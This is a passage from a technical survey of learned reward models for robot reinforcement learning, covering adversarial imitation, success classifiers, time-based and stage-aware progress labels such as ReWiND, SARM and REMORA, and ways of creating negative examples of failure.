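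The two parts of $f$ separate the task from hints about how to do it. The $h$ terms have the same form as FLORA's potential-based shaping, so they can absorb guidance that depends on the environment's dynamics. The function $g$ is the reward to keep. If both $g$ and the true reward depend only on the situation, AIRL can in theory recover the true reward up to an added constant.

So the objection to reusing a discriminator applies to GAIL but not in the same way to AIRL's $g$. A robot that learns from video loses much of this advantage, because AIRL needs the demonstrator's actions and a video doesn't contain them. *Rank2Reward* (Yang, Tjia and colleagues, 2024) adapted AIRL to video as a baseline, using an ordinary image classifier with the reward $\log D-\log(1-D)$. That version has no separate $g$ to reuse with another policy.

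### What the adversarial loop costs

GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of practice. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, four recordings of about 50 steps each were enough for a score of 3,614, slightly above the expert's 3,571, while behaviour cloning scored 51. Ho and Ermon used 25 million steps of practice on Hopper and three other simulated walking or running tasks, and 75 million on a simulated humanoid. They report that training the experts on the true reward took roughly as many. At the pace of ReWiND's real-robot practice, about 50,000 steps an hour, 25 million steps would take three weeks without a break, and 75 million about two months.

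This comparison puts GAIL at a disadvantage because its policies started from random parameters, and Ho and Ermon expected training to be much faster if they were initialised with behaviour cloning. Later methods also learn more from each attempt. One of the two aims of *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) was to reduce the amount of practice needed.

Its other aim was to remove a bias in the reward, which *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) also addresses. Some versions of GAIL use $\log D$ alone as the reward, which is always negative. Even a policy that matches the demonstrator gets −0.69 a step, so it can improve its total by ending the episode early, for example by knocking the cup off the table if that stops the episode. With $-\log(1-D)$, every step earns a positive reward, so a policy can gain by hovering over the plate, as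 it can with the hand-written cup reward. The difference of the two logarithms can take either sign, which removes the built-in preference for shorter or longer episodes. But the 2020 paper stresses the more general problem that the demonstrator's own behaviour is not guaranteed to be optimal under the discriminator's reward.

Training can also be unstable. On Reacher, where a simulated two-joint arm moves its tip to a target, GAIL with four demonstrations scored −67 on average, worse than random actions at −43. Behaviour cloning scored −11 and the expert −4. GAIL scored −6 with 11 demonstrations but −8 with 18, and results varied widely between attempts. Eight years later, Yang and colleagues still listed stable adversarial training among the unsolved problems of their own method.

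A discriminator must be retrained for every new task, because it has only learned to separate one policy's attempts from one set of demonstrations. ReWiND's policy also needs practice on each new task, but it doesn't need a new reward model.

### Success classifiers

A narrower classifier only has to recognise a finished task. Its positive examples are images of the cup on the plate, which are easier to collect than full demonstrations. Choosing the negative examples is difficult. If they all show an untouched cup, the classifier may give a high score to any image of an arm stretched over the plate, and a policy trained on that score will then learn to hold the pose.

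VICE (*Variational Inverse Control with Events*), by Justin Fu and colleagues (2018), takes its negative examples from the policy's own attempts during training. When the robot reaches a pose that the classifier scores highly even though the task isn't done, VICE adds images of that pose to the data as failures. But it also labels successful attempts as failures. Once the policy has learned to put the cup on the plate, its images look just like the positive examples, so the classifier's output for a finished task drifts towards 0.5.

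In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Avi Singh and colleagues, 2019), the robot occasionally shows a person an image from its own attempts and asks whether the task is complete. The answers give the classifier correct labels for some of the images that would otherwise count as failures by default. This takes less human effort than labelling every attempt, but someone has to be available while the robot practises.

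*DrS*, by Tongzhou Mu and colleagues (2024), trains a classifier to separate successful attempts from unsuccessful ones, regardless of their source. For longer tasks, it trains a classifier for each stage. The distinction between success and failure remains when the policy becomes good, so the final reward can still be used to train new policies on variants of the task. The method needs a reliable signal that each stage has ended, which is easy to get from a simulator but may be hard to get from a camera.

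In HIL-SERL, a system for training real robots with human help, Jianlan Luo and colleagues (2024) correct the reward before practice instead of during it. They train a success classifier on labelled images, collect more examples of the situations it gets wrong, and then keep it fixed while the policy learns. The resulting reward is sparse, but it works in their setting partly because people also demonstrate the task and take over during practice, so the policy succeeds often enough to learn from it.

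### What retraining corrects

The case for retraining is that nobody knows in advance which mistakes a policy will make. *On-Robot Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Contrastive Rewards* (Biza, Weng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using VIP, a method that learns from video how close an image is to a goal image. A VIP model gave a high score to an arm that matched its pose in the goal image but had not picked up the block. Reaching the pose is easier than grasping the block, so a learning policy tends to find this error early.

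Goal-Contrastive Rewards keeps VIP's training on successful videos and adds two terms to the objective. One pulls the model's representations of different goal images together, and the other pushes them away from representations of images taken near the end of recent failed attempts. The reward model trains continuously in a separate process while the policy learns, drawing failures from a buffer of the latest 20,000 steps. The policy receives the change in the model's score at each step, plus a separate signal for success.

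Biza and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with four training runs each. In all four runs, the policy learned to pick up a cube in two set-ups and to move a can, but it learned to stack blocks in only one. A frozen VIP reward led to success only on the easier cube set-up, and a VIP reward retrained on the policy's attempts did no better. VIP treats the end of each video as that video's goal, so extra videos of failure may not teach it that those endings are wrong for the task. Retraining helped only when the training objective marked failed endings as failures.

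Real robots trained with Goal-Contrastive Rewards learned to open a drawer, pick up a soft toy and open a kettle in one to two hours each, while training with a sparse reward alone didn't succeed. The system needed a success detector for each task to identify failed attempts. For the drawer and the toy, Biza and colleagues used software that outlines the object in the image and applied a hand-chosen threshold to the outline. For the kettle, they asked a vision-language model a yes-or-no question. How reliably the reward model could learn from failures therefore depended on how reliably these detectors identified them.

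### Retraining only part of the reward

Other methods keep some of the reward fixed and let the policy's attempts correct the rest. Rank2Reward has two separate parts. The first is a ranking function, trained once on the order of frames in demonstration videos, whose output $p_{\text{RF}}$ is higher for images that look further along in the task. The second is a discriminator that Yang and colleagues update at regular intervals during policy training, on demonstration images and the policy's accumulated attempts. The reward combines them:

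$$r(s)=\log p_{\text{RF}}(s)+\alpha\bigl[\log D(s)-\log(1-D(s))\bigr]$$

The number $\alpha$ weights the discriminator term. If the policy matched the demonstrator everywhere, that term would be zero, but the ranking would still guide the policy.

An experiment in a simulated maze shows why the ranking isn't enough by itself. Yang and colleagues trained the ranking on 20 demonstrations that led from one corner, round two walls, to the opposite corner. It gave high values to places the demonstrator had never visited, and moving towards higher values did not always lead to the goal. During policy training, the discriminator learned to lower the reward in those places.

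On a real arm, Rank2Reward learned to push an object around an obstacle in 4,391 steps and to open a drawer in 6,079. It also swept every object off a table, while GAIL left 60% of them there and failed at the other two tasks. Even the harder tasks took Rank2Reward less than two hours of practice. But both methods retrain a discriminator, so this comparison measures what the fixed ranking adds. It suggests that a reward learned once from demonstrations can supply much of the guidance that a discriminator lacks.

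The result did not hold on every benchmark. Biza and colleagues tried four image encoders for Rank2Reward, but it, GAIL and the video versions of VICE and AIRL still generally succeeded only on the easier cube task. Yang and colleagues also note that their discriminator is sensitive to background changes and that each task needs its own model.

*PROGRESSOR*, by Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, uses one model for all tasks. The model takes a first image, a current image and a goal image, and predicts the robot's progress as a normal distribution. The reward is the mean minus a penalty for uncertainty. The researchers pretrain the model on expert videos, then periodically update the whole model while the policy trains. Each update combines the original training on expert videos with a correction called *push-back*, which sets the target for the policy's attempts at 0.9 times the current prediction.

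Suppose the model gives a score of 0.8 when the robot closes its gripper beside the cup. One fully learned correction lowers the score to 0.72, and ten lower it to 0.28. If the robot is holding the cup, the correction lowers that score too, but training on similar images from the expert videos raises it again. Push-back needs no success detector because it lowers the scores of all the policy's attempts, successful or not.

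Ayalew and colleagues compared versions with and without push-back on six Meta-World tasks, with five runs of 1.5 million steps each. Push-back helped most on the harder tasks, such as opening a door and hammering. Without it, the frozen model still did better than every competing method at opening a drawer and reaching a target. Push-back did some harm in the reaching task, where the policy succeeded early but its return fell as training continued. They suggest this probably happened because the updates kept penalising attempts that already resembled the expert's. PROGRESSOR does without a success detector by assuming that the policy's attempts fall short of the expert's, which is no longer true once the policy gets good.

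Their real-robot experiments did not use push-back. They froze a model trained on videos of people in kitchens and, for each of four tasks, used its scores to weight the actions in 40 demonstrations, half of which had failed. This worked better on average than weighting by three other frozen reward models, including VIP. But no policy was practising against the reward, so the result doesn't show that the frozen model would still work if a policy could exploit its errors.

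*ProgAgent* (2026) trains a similar progress model for robots that learn continually. Its version of push-back moves the model's predictions on the policy's attempts towards zero progress and high uncertainty.

### Learning a reward without an adversary

Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025), in *SR-Reward*, remove the policy from reward learning altogether. Their reward measures how strongly an action leads into behaviour that is common in the demonstrations. It uses a *successor representation*, a running forecast of the features that will appear later if the demonstrator continues. For a feature vector $\phi(s,a)$, the forecast satisfies

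$$M(s_t,a_t)=\phi(s_t,a_t)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[M(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\bigr]$$

so that it equals the present features plus the discounted forecast for the next step. A network can learn this from consecutive steps of the recordings, and the reward is the length of the vector $M$. Azad and colleagues train the network at the same time as the policy for convenience, but the policy's behaviour never enters its data, so this is not online retraining.

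Neural networks often give values that are too high for unfamiliar inputs. To counter this, Azad and colleagues add small random changes to the demonstrated situations and actions and train the network to give a lower reward the further each altered example is from the original. In a test with a simulated hand moving an object, they added increasing noise to expert recordings. The total reward dropped steeply if training had included the altered examples, and only modestly otherwise.

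The resulting policies were competitive with behaviour cloning and with offline reinforcement learning on true rewards. However, the experiments used the simulator's state rather than images, and the method needs recorded actions, so ordinary videos of people wouldn't be enough. Azad and colleagues also recommend it more for offline learning than for a robot that explores. Their altered examples stay close to the demonstrations, while a practising robot soon reaches situations that are much further away, such as a cup lying on its side under the table.

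## Task progress as the reward label

Unlike SR-Reward, some reward models can learn from video alone, using labels based on time. If a person takes eight seconds to put the cup on the plate, none of the task is done in the first frame and all of it is done in the last, so software can give frame $t$ of a $T$-frame recording the label $t/T$. At thirty frames a second, the recording has 240 frames, so frame 60 gets 0.25 and frame 180 gets 0.75. A reward model that learns to predict these labels from images and an instruction gives the robot a dense reward. The labels don't depend on the robot's own attempts, so the model can stay frozen while the policy trains.

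Progress labels require no manual annotation, which makes large public collections usable. A person who spent one minute labeling each of the 356,000 public recordings in ReWiND's training data would need about 5,900 hours, or three working years.

Progress also gives each image a fixed target. In adversarial training, the target for an image moves as the policy changes. In a ranking method such as Rank2Reward, the target depends on which other frame the image is compared with. Zhang and colleagues chose progress for ReWiND partly because they consider fixed targets more stable to train on.

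### Progress, success, distance and value

Many reward models return a number between 0 and 1, but the numbers can mean different things. The survey by Liang and colleagues sorts 114 methods by what their output represents. The table compares four common outputs for a cup that slips from the gripper halfway to the plate.

| Output | What it estimates | When the cup slips |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | How much of the task is done | Falls, because the robot has to grasp the cup again |
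| Success probability | Whether the task is complete | Stays near 0, as it was before the slip |
| Distance to a goal image | How much the scene differs from a picture of the finished task | May hardly change if the cup lands near the plate |
| Value function | The future reward if a given policy continues | Falls a little if that policy usually recovers, and a lot if it doesn't |

Progress is most closely related to the value function. Suppose every step costs one point until the task is done. A demonstrator who finishes at frame $T$ will pay $T-t$ more points from frame $t$ on, so

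$$V(t)=-(T-t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1+\frac{V(t)}{T}=\frac{t}{T}$$

The progress label is therefore the demonstrator's value function, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and it measures how close the person was to finishing. A clumsier robot in the same situation would have a lower value, because it would need more steps or might never finish.

Yecheng Jason Ma, who also led the work on Eureka, used this link between time and value with colleagues in VIP (2022). A neural network $\phi$ turns each image into a list of numbers, and the value of an image $o$ for a goal image $g$ is the negative distance between the two lists:

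$$V(o,g)=-\lVert\phi(o)-\phi(g)\rVert$$

Distances between ordinary image features don't necessarily reflect progress on a task. A shadow falling across the table might change the features more than moving the cup to the plate would. VIP therefore trains the features on videos of people, treating a late frame as the goal and assigning a reward of −1 to each step before it. Training pushes each frame's value towards the discounted value of the next frame minus one. The feature distance to the goal then approximates the number of steps left, and the robot's reward is the decrease in that distance at each step.

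A frozen VIP model can score any task given an image of the finished scene. But a scene can look like the goal image when the task isn't done, as when the arm matched its goal pose without the block. ReWiND replaces the goal image with a written instruction and directly predicts the fraction of the task completed.

### ReWiND's reward model

ReWiND processes its inputs with two pretrained networks that stay frozen while the reward model trains. DINOv2, an image encoder with 86 million parameters, turns each frame into 768 numbers, and a small sentence encoder turns the instruction into 384 numbers. The trained parts are a four-layer transformer, which combines the instruction with the frames so far, and a small network, which then outputs a progress score for each frame. Zhang and colleagues kept the encoders frozen because they had at most about 100 demonstrations from the robot's own workspace.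 In early experiments, adjusting the encoders sometimes made the model worse on new tasks.

The main part of the training loss is a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(R(o_{1:t},z)-\frac{t}{T}\Bigr)^2+\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(o'_{1:t},z)^2$$

Here $R$ is the reward model, $o_{1:t}$ are the frames up to $t$, $z$ is the instruction, and $o'$ is a video of some other task. The first sum trains the model to predict $t/T$. The second trains it to predict zero progress for a video that doesn't match the instruction, since it could otherwise learn to ignore the instruction. About a fifth of the training examples are mismatched this way. ReWiND also plays parts of the videos backwards to create examples of lost progress, which the next section covers.

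The model also needs information about the order of the frames, because a transformer does not automatically take order into account and the frames of a drawer opening look much the same as those of a drawer closing. The usual remedy is to add a position code to every frame. However, ReWiND reduces each video to 16 evenly spaced frames, so the eighth frame of a complete demonstration always has the label 0.5. With a code on every frame, the model could predict the labels perfectly without using the images.

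ReWiND adds a position code only to the first frame, so the model can compare later frames with the start. Leaving the later frames without codes makes elapsed time harder for the model to infer, but probably doesn't hide it completely. For example, if a layer averages over all the frames so far, the first frame's code makes up less of the average as more frames arrive.

The usual test of a progress model is its *value-order correlation* (VOC), which measures how closely the scores on a successful video rise with the frame number. For $n$ frames with no tied scores, the rank version is

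$$\text{VOC}=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between frame $i$'s position in the video and the position of its score when all the scores are in ascending order. Scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 have one neighbouring pair in the wrong order and a VOC of 0.9. Perfect order gives 1, and steadily falling scores give −1. Some papers use ordinary correlation instead, which also depends on how close the scores are to a straight line. In both versions, a clock that ignores the video gets a perfect result, a weakness that a later section examines.

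In an ablation by Zhang and colleagues, putting position codes on every frame raised the correlation on demonstrations of unseen Meta-World tasks from 0.79 to 0.85. But it made the model worse at ranking rollouts from a policy at different points in its training, with two failures, two near misses and two successes for each task. The correlation between the model's ranking and the true ranking fell from 0.82 to 0.71. Testing only on successful demonstrations would therefore have favored the worse reward model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model with position codes on every frame had learned to predict a rising score for any video.

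### When time and achievement separate

A frame's label is right only if achievement advances steadily with time. Small departures are common even in good demonstrations.

Suppose the demonstrator pauses for two seconds of the eight-second cup task to check where the plate is. Nothing in the scene changes, but the label rises by 0.25. A model that learns this pattern may give a rising score to a robot that is stuck with the cup in its gripper. A failed grasp causes a similar error, because the label keeps rising while the gripper closes beside the cup, opens and tries again.

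Labels based on time handle necessary detours better than labels based on distance to a goal image. An arm may have to back away from a cup to get round a bottle or change its grip. Liang and colleagues point out that a distance-based label can treat this retreat as lost progress, whereas a time-based label can treat it as progress. However, a time-based label can just as easily treat a pointless retreat as progress.

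Different speeds do no harm if the difference is uniform. Someone who does everything at half speed doubles both $t$ and $T$, and the label stays the same. The trouble starts when one stage takes longer and the others don't. Imagine two people folding a crumpled towel:

- The first person flattens it in 20 seconds and folds it in 40, so the flat towel gets the label $20/60 = 0.33$.
- The second person needs 50 seconds to flatten it and 40 to fold it, so the flat towel gets $50/90 = 0.56$.

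A model trained on both recordings minimizes squared error by predicting the average, 0.44. Some labels also put the towels in the wrong order. The first person's towel is labeled 0.50 ten seconds into folding, while the second person's flat, unfolded towel is labeled 0.56. A third recording that began with a flat towel would label it 0.

Labels can be less consistent in real data than in this example. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that a fully flattened T-shirt could receive labels anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. *SARM* accepts that labels based on frame numbers may be good enough for short tasks of fairly constant length, such as picking up a cup.

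### Marking the stages

SARM, short for stage-aware reward modelling, ties the label to events in the task. Annotators watch each demonstration and record the first and last frame of every stage. The software then works out the average share of a demonstration that each stage takes, $\bar\alpha_k$, and labels a frame in stage $k$ with

$$y_t=P_{k-1}+\bar\alpha_k\,\frac{t-s_k}{e_k-s_k}$$

where $s_k$ and $e_k$ are the stage's first and last frames and $P_{k-1}$ is the sum of the average shares of all earlier stages. Flattening took 33% of the first towel recording and 56% of the second, an average of 44%. The flat towel now has the label 0.44 in both, and a towel that is a quarter of the way through folding has 0.58 in both. The clock still sets the label *within* a stage, but an unusually long stage no longer shifts the labels of the others.

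The reward model has two parts. One predicts the current stage of the task from camera images and joint positions, and the other predicts how far the robot has got within that stage. The software combines the two predictions into an overall score.

Chen and colleagues had annotators mark 500 T-shirt demonstrations with a coarse set of stages and 200 others with a finer set. They discarded recordings with an incomplete sequence of stages or serious mistakes. On held-out demonstrations, SARM's mean squared error was 0.009, compared with 0.019 for ReWiND's method. This comparison favours SARM, because the correct answers came from the same kind of stage labels that SARM was trained on.

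A test on robot rollouts is more convincing. Chen and colleagues used each model's scores to sort 36 attempts at folding a T-shirt into successes, partial successes and failures. SARM's scores put 35 in the right group and ReWiND's put 27. For unloading dishes from a rack, a shorter task without cloth, SARM's scores sorted 30 attempts correctly and ReWiND's sorted 28. SARM's scores also produced better policies for folding T-shirts.

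The experiment offers some guidance on how to use annotators' time. A model trained only on the 500 coarsely marked demonstrations sorted 32 of the T-shirt attempts correctly, while one trained only on the 200 finely marked demonstrations sorted 20 correctly. The two sets contained different recordings, so this isn't a clean test of coarse against fine labels. Chen and colleagues think the smaller set covered too few of the situations that arise in practice, such as failed grasps and recoveries.

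REDS uses the stages more directly. Kim, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations*, treat the number of the current stage as the reward. For opening a door, the reward has one level while the gripper reaches for the handle and a higher one while it pulls. The main part of the loss is

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the model's scores and the stage numbers. The loss is 0 when the two rise and fall together, whatever scale the model uses. A staircase gives no guidance within a stage, so a second term favours higher scores for later frames. A third trains the model to recognise the current stage from recent images by comparing them with a text description of each stage. The robot therefore needs no stage labels while it practises.

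A program marked the stages in the simulated Meta-World tasks, and people marked them for real furniture assembly. REDS also requires robot practice before its reward is final. Kim and colleagues train a policy on the first version of the reward model, add that policy's attempts to the data, and fine-tune the model on them, because a model trained only on expert recordings may reward the wrong things. They then freeze the model and use it to train new policies. In Meta-World, policies learned faster with REDS than with competing rewards learned from video, and on some tasks REDS beat the benchmark's hand-written dense reward. Kim and colleagues also used REDS to train a real robot to assemble furniture.

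When Chen and colleagues trained a version of REDS on their T-shirt data, its error was 0.036, four times SARM's. They attribute the error to the reward's staircase shape, which the second term smooths only slightly. The reference labels rise steadily within each stage, so a staircase was bound to increase the error.

Stage labels lose some of the generality that made progress attractive, because someone has to define the stages of each new task and mark them in the recordings. *SARM2* (2026) tries to avoid this by using the same 22 basic actions as stages for many tasks. It classifies what the robot is doing as one of these actions and passes the result to a network that estimates value for all the tasks.

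### Marking mistakes and retries

Stage labels account for the slow flattening of a towel but not for a fumble within a stage. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReTVL, which needs an annotator to mark only one extra frame per fumble, where the person starts to correct the mistake. That frame is usually easier to agree on than the one where the mistake began.

Away from these marks, ReTVL still uses $t/T$. Around each mark, it replaces the label with comparisons. A frame from before the mistake should score higher than one near the mark, and so should a frame from after the recovery. For a preferred frame history $h^+$ and a worse one $h^-$, the loss is

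$$\mathcal{L}=-w\,\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{V(h^+)-V(h^-)}{c}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $c$ sets how sharply the comparison counts. The weight $w$ shrinks as the preferred frame gets further from the mark, since it becomes less certain that the frame belongs to the same mistake. The loss only sets an order, so nobody has to decide whether a crooked block costs 0.1 or 0.3 of the progress. Qin and colleagues report that simply subtracting a penalty from the progress label around each retry worked poorly.

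ReTVL was trained on 30 annotated recordings for each of four real tasks: picking up a spoon, stacking blocks, folding a towel and opening a drawer. It was then tested on 20 new recordings of each task and compared with three existing methods. The most similar was RECAP-Value, the ReTVL team's own implementation of the value function from *π*0.6*, which learns from the number of steps left. The two had almost identical VOC on clean demonstrations, 0.987 for ReTVL and 0.985 for RECAP-Value. But ReTVL scored the frame before a mistake higher than the retry in 74% of comparisons, while RECAP-Value did so in only 30%. On a measure of how well drops in the score matched the marked retries, where 1 is perfect, ReTVL reached 0.797 and RECAP-Value 0.372. The general-purpose model ROBOMETER had the highest VOC, 0.994, but scored the earlier frame higher in only 9% of comparisons.

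REMORA combines stages with marked errors. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) lower the label during each marked error at the same rate it had been rising, but never below zero. Suppose a stage runs from 0.4 to 0.8 over 100 frames, and the robot drops a bottle halfway through and needs 20 frames to deal with it. The label falls from 0.60 to 0.52 during the error, then rises more than twice as fast as before to reach 0.8 by the end of the stage. Losing an object in an instant would barely lower the label, even if it ruined the task, because the size of the fall depends on how long the error lasts, not how serious it is.

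The reward labels also include credit for any stage that is already complete when a recording starts. In one of the two tasks, a robot moves a parcel to the centre, turns it so that the address label faces up, pushes it away and returns to its starting pose. If the address label already faces up, the recording starts with credit for the turning stage.

An arm at rest can look much the same at the beginning and end of a task, so a model trained on squared error may predict a progress value in the middle that fits neither. REMORA instead keeps a memory of earlier images and predicts a probability for each level of progress. It then picks the likely level closest to its previous estimate.

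Wang and colleagues marked stages and errors in 3,156 recordings, about 16 hours of robot operation, and report that REMORA predicted progress more accurately than SARM on both tasks. But the parcel recordings contain only 18 marked errors, compared with 400 in the bottle-scanning task, so the parcel result provides little evidence about how well REMORA handles mistakes. Every recording ends in success, so the data include recoveries but no attempts that ended in failure.

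An easier way to create the setbacks is to edit the video. According to Liang and colleagues, *World Value Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes short stretches of a demonstration with their $t/T$ labels and keeps, repeats or reverses the frames. The labels stay constant over repeated frames and fall over reversed ones, so the model learns from stalls and setbacks that nobody had to mark. The paper's benchmark tests value estimates on 800 recordings of 15 tasks, which include hesitation and retries.

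These methods repair different faults. The table compares their labels in the three cases that cause trouble for $t/T$.

| Label | What people mark | One stage takes unusually long | Demonstrator pauses | Demonstrator retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t/T$ alone | Nothing | Shifts the other labels | Label rises | Label rises |
| Edited frames, Wang and colleagues | Nothing | Shifts the other labels | Rises in real pauses, level in artificial ones | Rises in real retries, falls in reversed frames |
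| ReTVL, Qin and colleagues | One frame per retry | Shifts the other labels | Label rises | Falls, then recovers |
| SARM, Chen and colleagues | Start and end of each stage | Corrected | Label rises | Label rises |
| REDS, Kim and colleagues | Stage of each frame | Corrected | Stage number stays level | Stage number stays level |
| REMORA, Wang and colleagues | Stages and error frames | Corrected | Label rises | Falls, then recovers |

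### Checking steps instead of estimating progress

A reward could also avoid the overall score. *RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) keeps a counter of completed steps and uses a vision-language model (VLM) to check whether the current step is finished. For the towel, the question would be whether it is flat, and the answer doesn't depend on whether flattening took 20 seconds or 50.

RoboStep needs no demonstrations or human labels. One VLM splits the task into steps in advance. For each step, it writes a dense reward function and describes what the finished step looks like. During practice, a smaller VLM compares the current image with one from the start of the attempt, and sometimes with recent images too. If it judges the step complete, a step counter advances, the robot gets a one-time bonus, and the next step's reward function replaces the current one. The counter also keeps a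 record of earlier progress, which a score based on a single image does not.

On 75 simulated tasks, policies trained from scratch with RoboStep averaged 49.0%, while the best of five image-based progress rewards reached 11.8%. This gap overstates the benefit of counting steps, because RoboStep's dense reward functions use exact simulator state, while the five progress models had only images. The reward within each step therefore depends on privileged state, even though a camera is enough to decide when the step ends.

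A more controlled experiment used the same reward functions in both conditions, and simulator rules determined when each step was complete. When policies received the step number as an input, they averaged 67.8% with only the current step's function active and 42.8% with all the functions active at once. Without the step number, the averages were 46.9% and 40.2%. Much of the gain therefore came from telling the policy where it was in the task, which a better progress label would not do by itself.

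For rigid objects, using the VLM to detect completed steps led to 56.6% success, compared with 72.1% for the simulator's rules. The VLM did better with liquids (51.9% against 39.5%) and slightly better with cloth and other deformable objects (31.5% against 27.0%), for which a rule about exact positions is hard to write. On the deformable objects, however, a plain reward for finishing the task did better than either, at 35.2%.

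## Teaching the reward model what failure looks like

Progress labels come from recordings of successful attempts, even when annotators have marked the stages and mistakes. A robot that has just started practising mostly fails, so its reward model has to score many videos unlike any in its training data. Unlike adversarial methods, a frozen reward model can't learn from those failures during practice, so it has to learn about dropped cups and missed grasps beforehand.

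Public robot data includes few failed attempts because laboratories recorded most of it for behaviour cloning, which has little use for them. Researchers therefore turn successful recordings into *negative examples*, training data for behaviour that should receive a low score. How they do this determines which mistakes the model can learn to detect.

### Wrong instructions and reversed videos

The easiest negative example to make is a good video paired with the wrong instruction. ReWiND labels such pairs as zero progress, which teaches the model that success at another task doesn't count. But if software picks the video at random, the model can often reject it easily, for example because no cup appears in it. These pairs also don't teach the model to recognize a failed attempt at the right task, where the objects match the instruction but the arm closes its gripper beside the cup and moves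 to the plate without it.

*Video rewinding* imitates a failure at the right task. In ReWiND, Zhang and colleagues stop a demonstration of $T$ frames at a random frame $i$ and then play the previous $k$ frames backwards. The labels rise as usual until the turn and then fall:

$$\frac{1}{T},\ \frac{2}{T},\ \dots,\ \frac{i}{T},\ \frac{i-1}{T},\ \dots,\ \frac{i-k}{T}$$

For example, a ten-frame clip of a robot picking up a cup might be reversed at frame 6 for three frames. The model receives frames 1 to 6, followed by frames 5, 4 and 3. Their labels are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, then 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Frames 7 to 10 are not used. If the gripper has just grasped the cup at frame 6, the reversed frames look like the robot letting go of it.

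Rewinding also makes counting frames a bad strategy. The ninth image is labeled 0.3 in the edited clip and 0.9 in the original, so the model has to use the content of the images to tell the clips apart.

When Zhang and colleagues removed rewinding, the model's correlation with the true ranking of policy rollouts fell from 0.82 to 0.56. The average gap in reward between failures, near misses and successes also shrank, from 0.41 to 0.27.

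A reversed video is still a poor copy of many accidents. A cup that slips from a height of 20 centimetres lands in about a fifth of a second, or six frames at 30 frames a second, while a reversed two-second lift lasts 60 frames. The real cup may also tip over or roll off the table, whereas the reversed one returns exactly to where it started. Liang and colleagues similarly note in their survey that rewinding teaches a model to score backward playback lower, but real accidents unfold forwards. Zhang and colleagues accept that some rewound sequences are physically impossible and argue that they do no harm, because a robot will never produce them. That seems right, but it doesn't help the model recognise real accidents.

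### Rewriting the instruction to fit the video

A wrong instruction is a more useful training example if it nearly fits the video. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to generate failures from Open X-Embodiment. A VLM describes a successful video in detail, and a language model writes new instructions that the same video satisfies only partly or not at all. A VLM then discards instructions that don't suit the video or its assigned score.

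In one of their examples, a robot puts a pepper into a pot on a stove. The video gets partial credit when paired with the instruction to place the pepper on a shelf, because the robot did move the pepper, but no credit when paired with the instruction to clean the pot. The pepper and the pot are visible in both cases, so the model has to learn how the action relates to the instruction.

Lee and colleagues also clip successful videos at an early, middle or late point and keep the original instruction. This teaches the model that reaching for the cup doesn't complete the task. Clipping matters more for RoboReward, which gives one score to a whole attempt, than it would for ReWiND, which scores every frame and already learns from low labels on early frames. However, a clipped video shows a good attempt that stops too soon and contains no mistakes.

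RoboReward scores each attempt from 1, for no relevant change, to 5, for meeting every requirement of the task. A score of 4 means the robot missed one minor requirement. Lee and colleagues chose this scale after an experiment on three simulated tasks. In that experiment, policies trained on learned progress scores improved faster than those trained on learned yes-or-no judgments, and five levels worked about as well as a continuous scale.

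The training data also includes real failures from RoboArena, a project where people run different policies on the same type of robot and score the attempts. Lee and colleagues then removed the artificial negatives from the training data of a four-billion-parameter model. The table shows the average error in points on the five-point scale.

| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena attempts only |
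|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without clipped videos or rewritten instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

All three versions trained on RoboArena's real failures. Lee and colleagues conclude that failures from one type of robot are not enough for a model that has to judge many robots and scenes.

The result is less decisive than the first column suggests because, outside RoboArena, the benchmark's negative examples come from the same rewriting and clipping as the training data, although people checked each one. A model trained on such examples naturally does better on them. Only the RoboArena attempts include failures that robots really produced, and on those attempts the artificial negatives made almost no difference. The experiment doesn't show whether they would help with real failures on other robots.

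### Comparing attempts that nobody can score

Even if we had a collection of real failures, someone would have to label them. Suppose the arm lifts the cup, drops it and then nudges it to within a centimetre of the plate. One annotator might score the last frame 0.2 and another 0.6, and each would have to score all the earlier frames too. But both would agree that the attempt is worse than a demonstration that ends with the cup on the plate.

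ROBOMETER learns from this kind of agreement. Liang and colleagues train a single VLM with three outputs: the progress at each frame of a video, whether the task is complete at that frame, and which of two videos carries out the instruction better. The training loss adds the three errors together:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{progress}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{success}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}}$$

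For the preference, the model computes a number $q$ from both videos, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns it into the probability that the first video is better. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}}=\begin{cases}-\log\sigma(q) & \text{if the first video is better}\\ -\log\bigl(1-\sigma(q)\bigr) & \text{if the second video is better}\end{cases}$$

Software can build the pairs without asking anyone to compare videos:

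- It pairs a demonstration with a failed attempt at the same instruction and marks the demonstration as better. The failure needs no progress label.
- It pairs videos of two different tasks and supplies the instruction for one of them. The matching video is better, and the other has a progress target of zero.
- It pairs a stretch of a demonstration with a rewound version, whose progress labels fall during the reversed part.

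Both videos have eight frames, so the model can't use length as a sign of quality.

The preference loss affects the robot's reward only indirectly, because the reward is the progress output and $q$ comes from a separate output. Both outputs depend on the same internal features, so features that help the model tell a bad attempt from a good one are also available for estimating progress. An unlabelled failure can influence the reward only through this shared part of the network.

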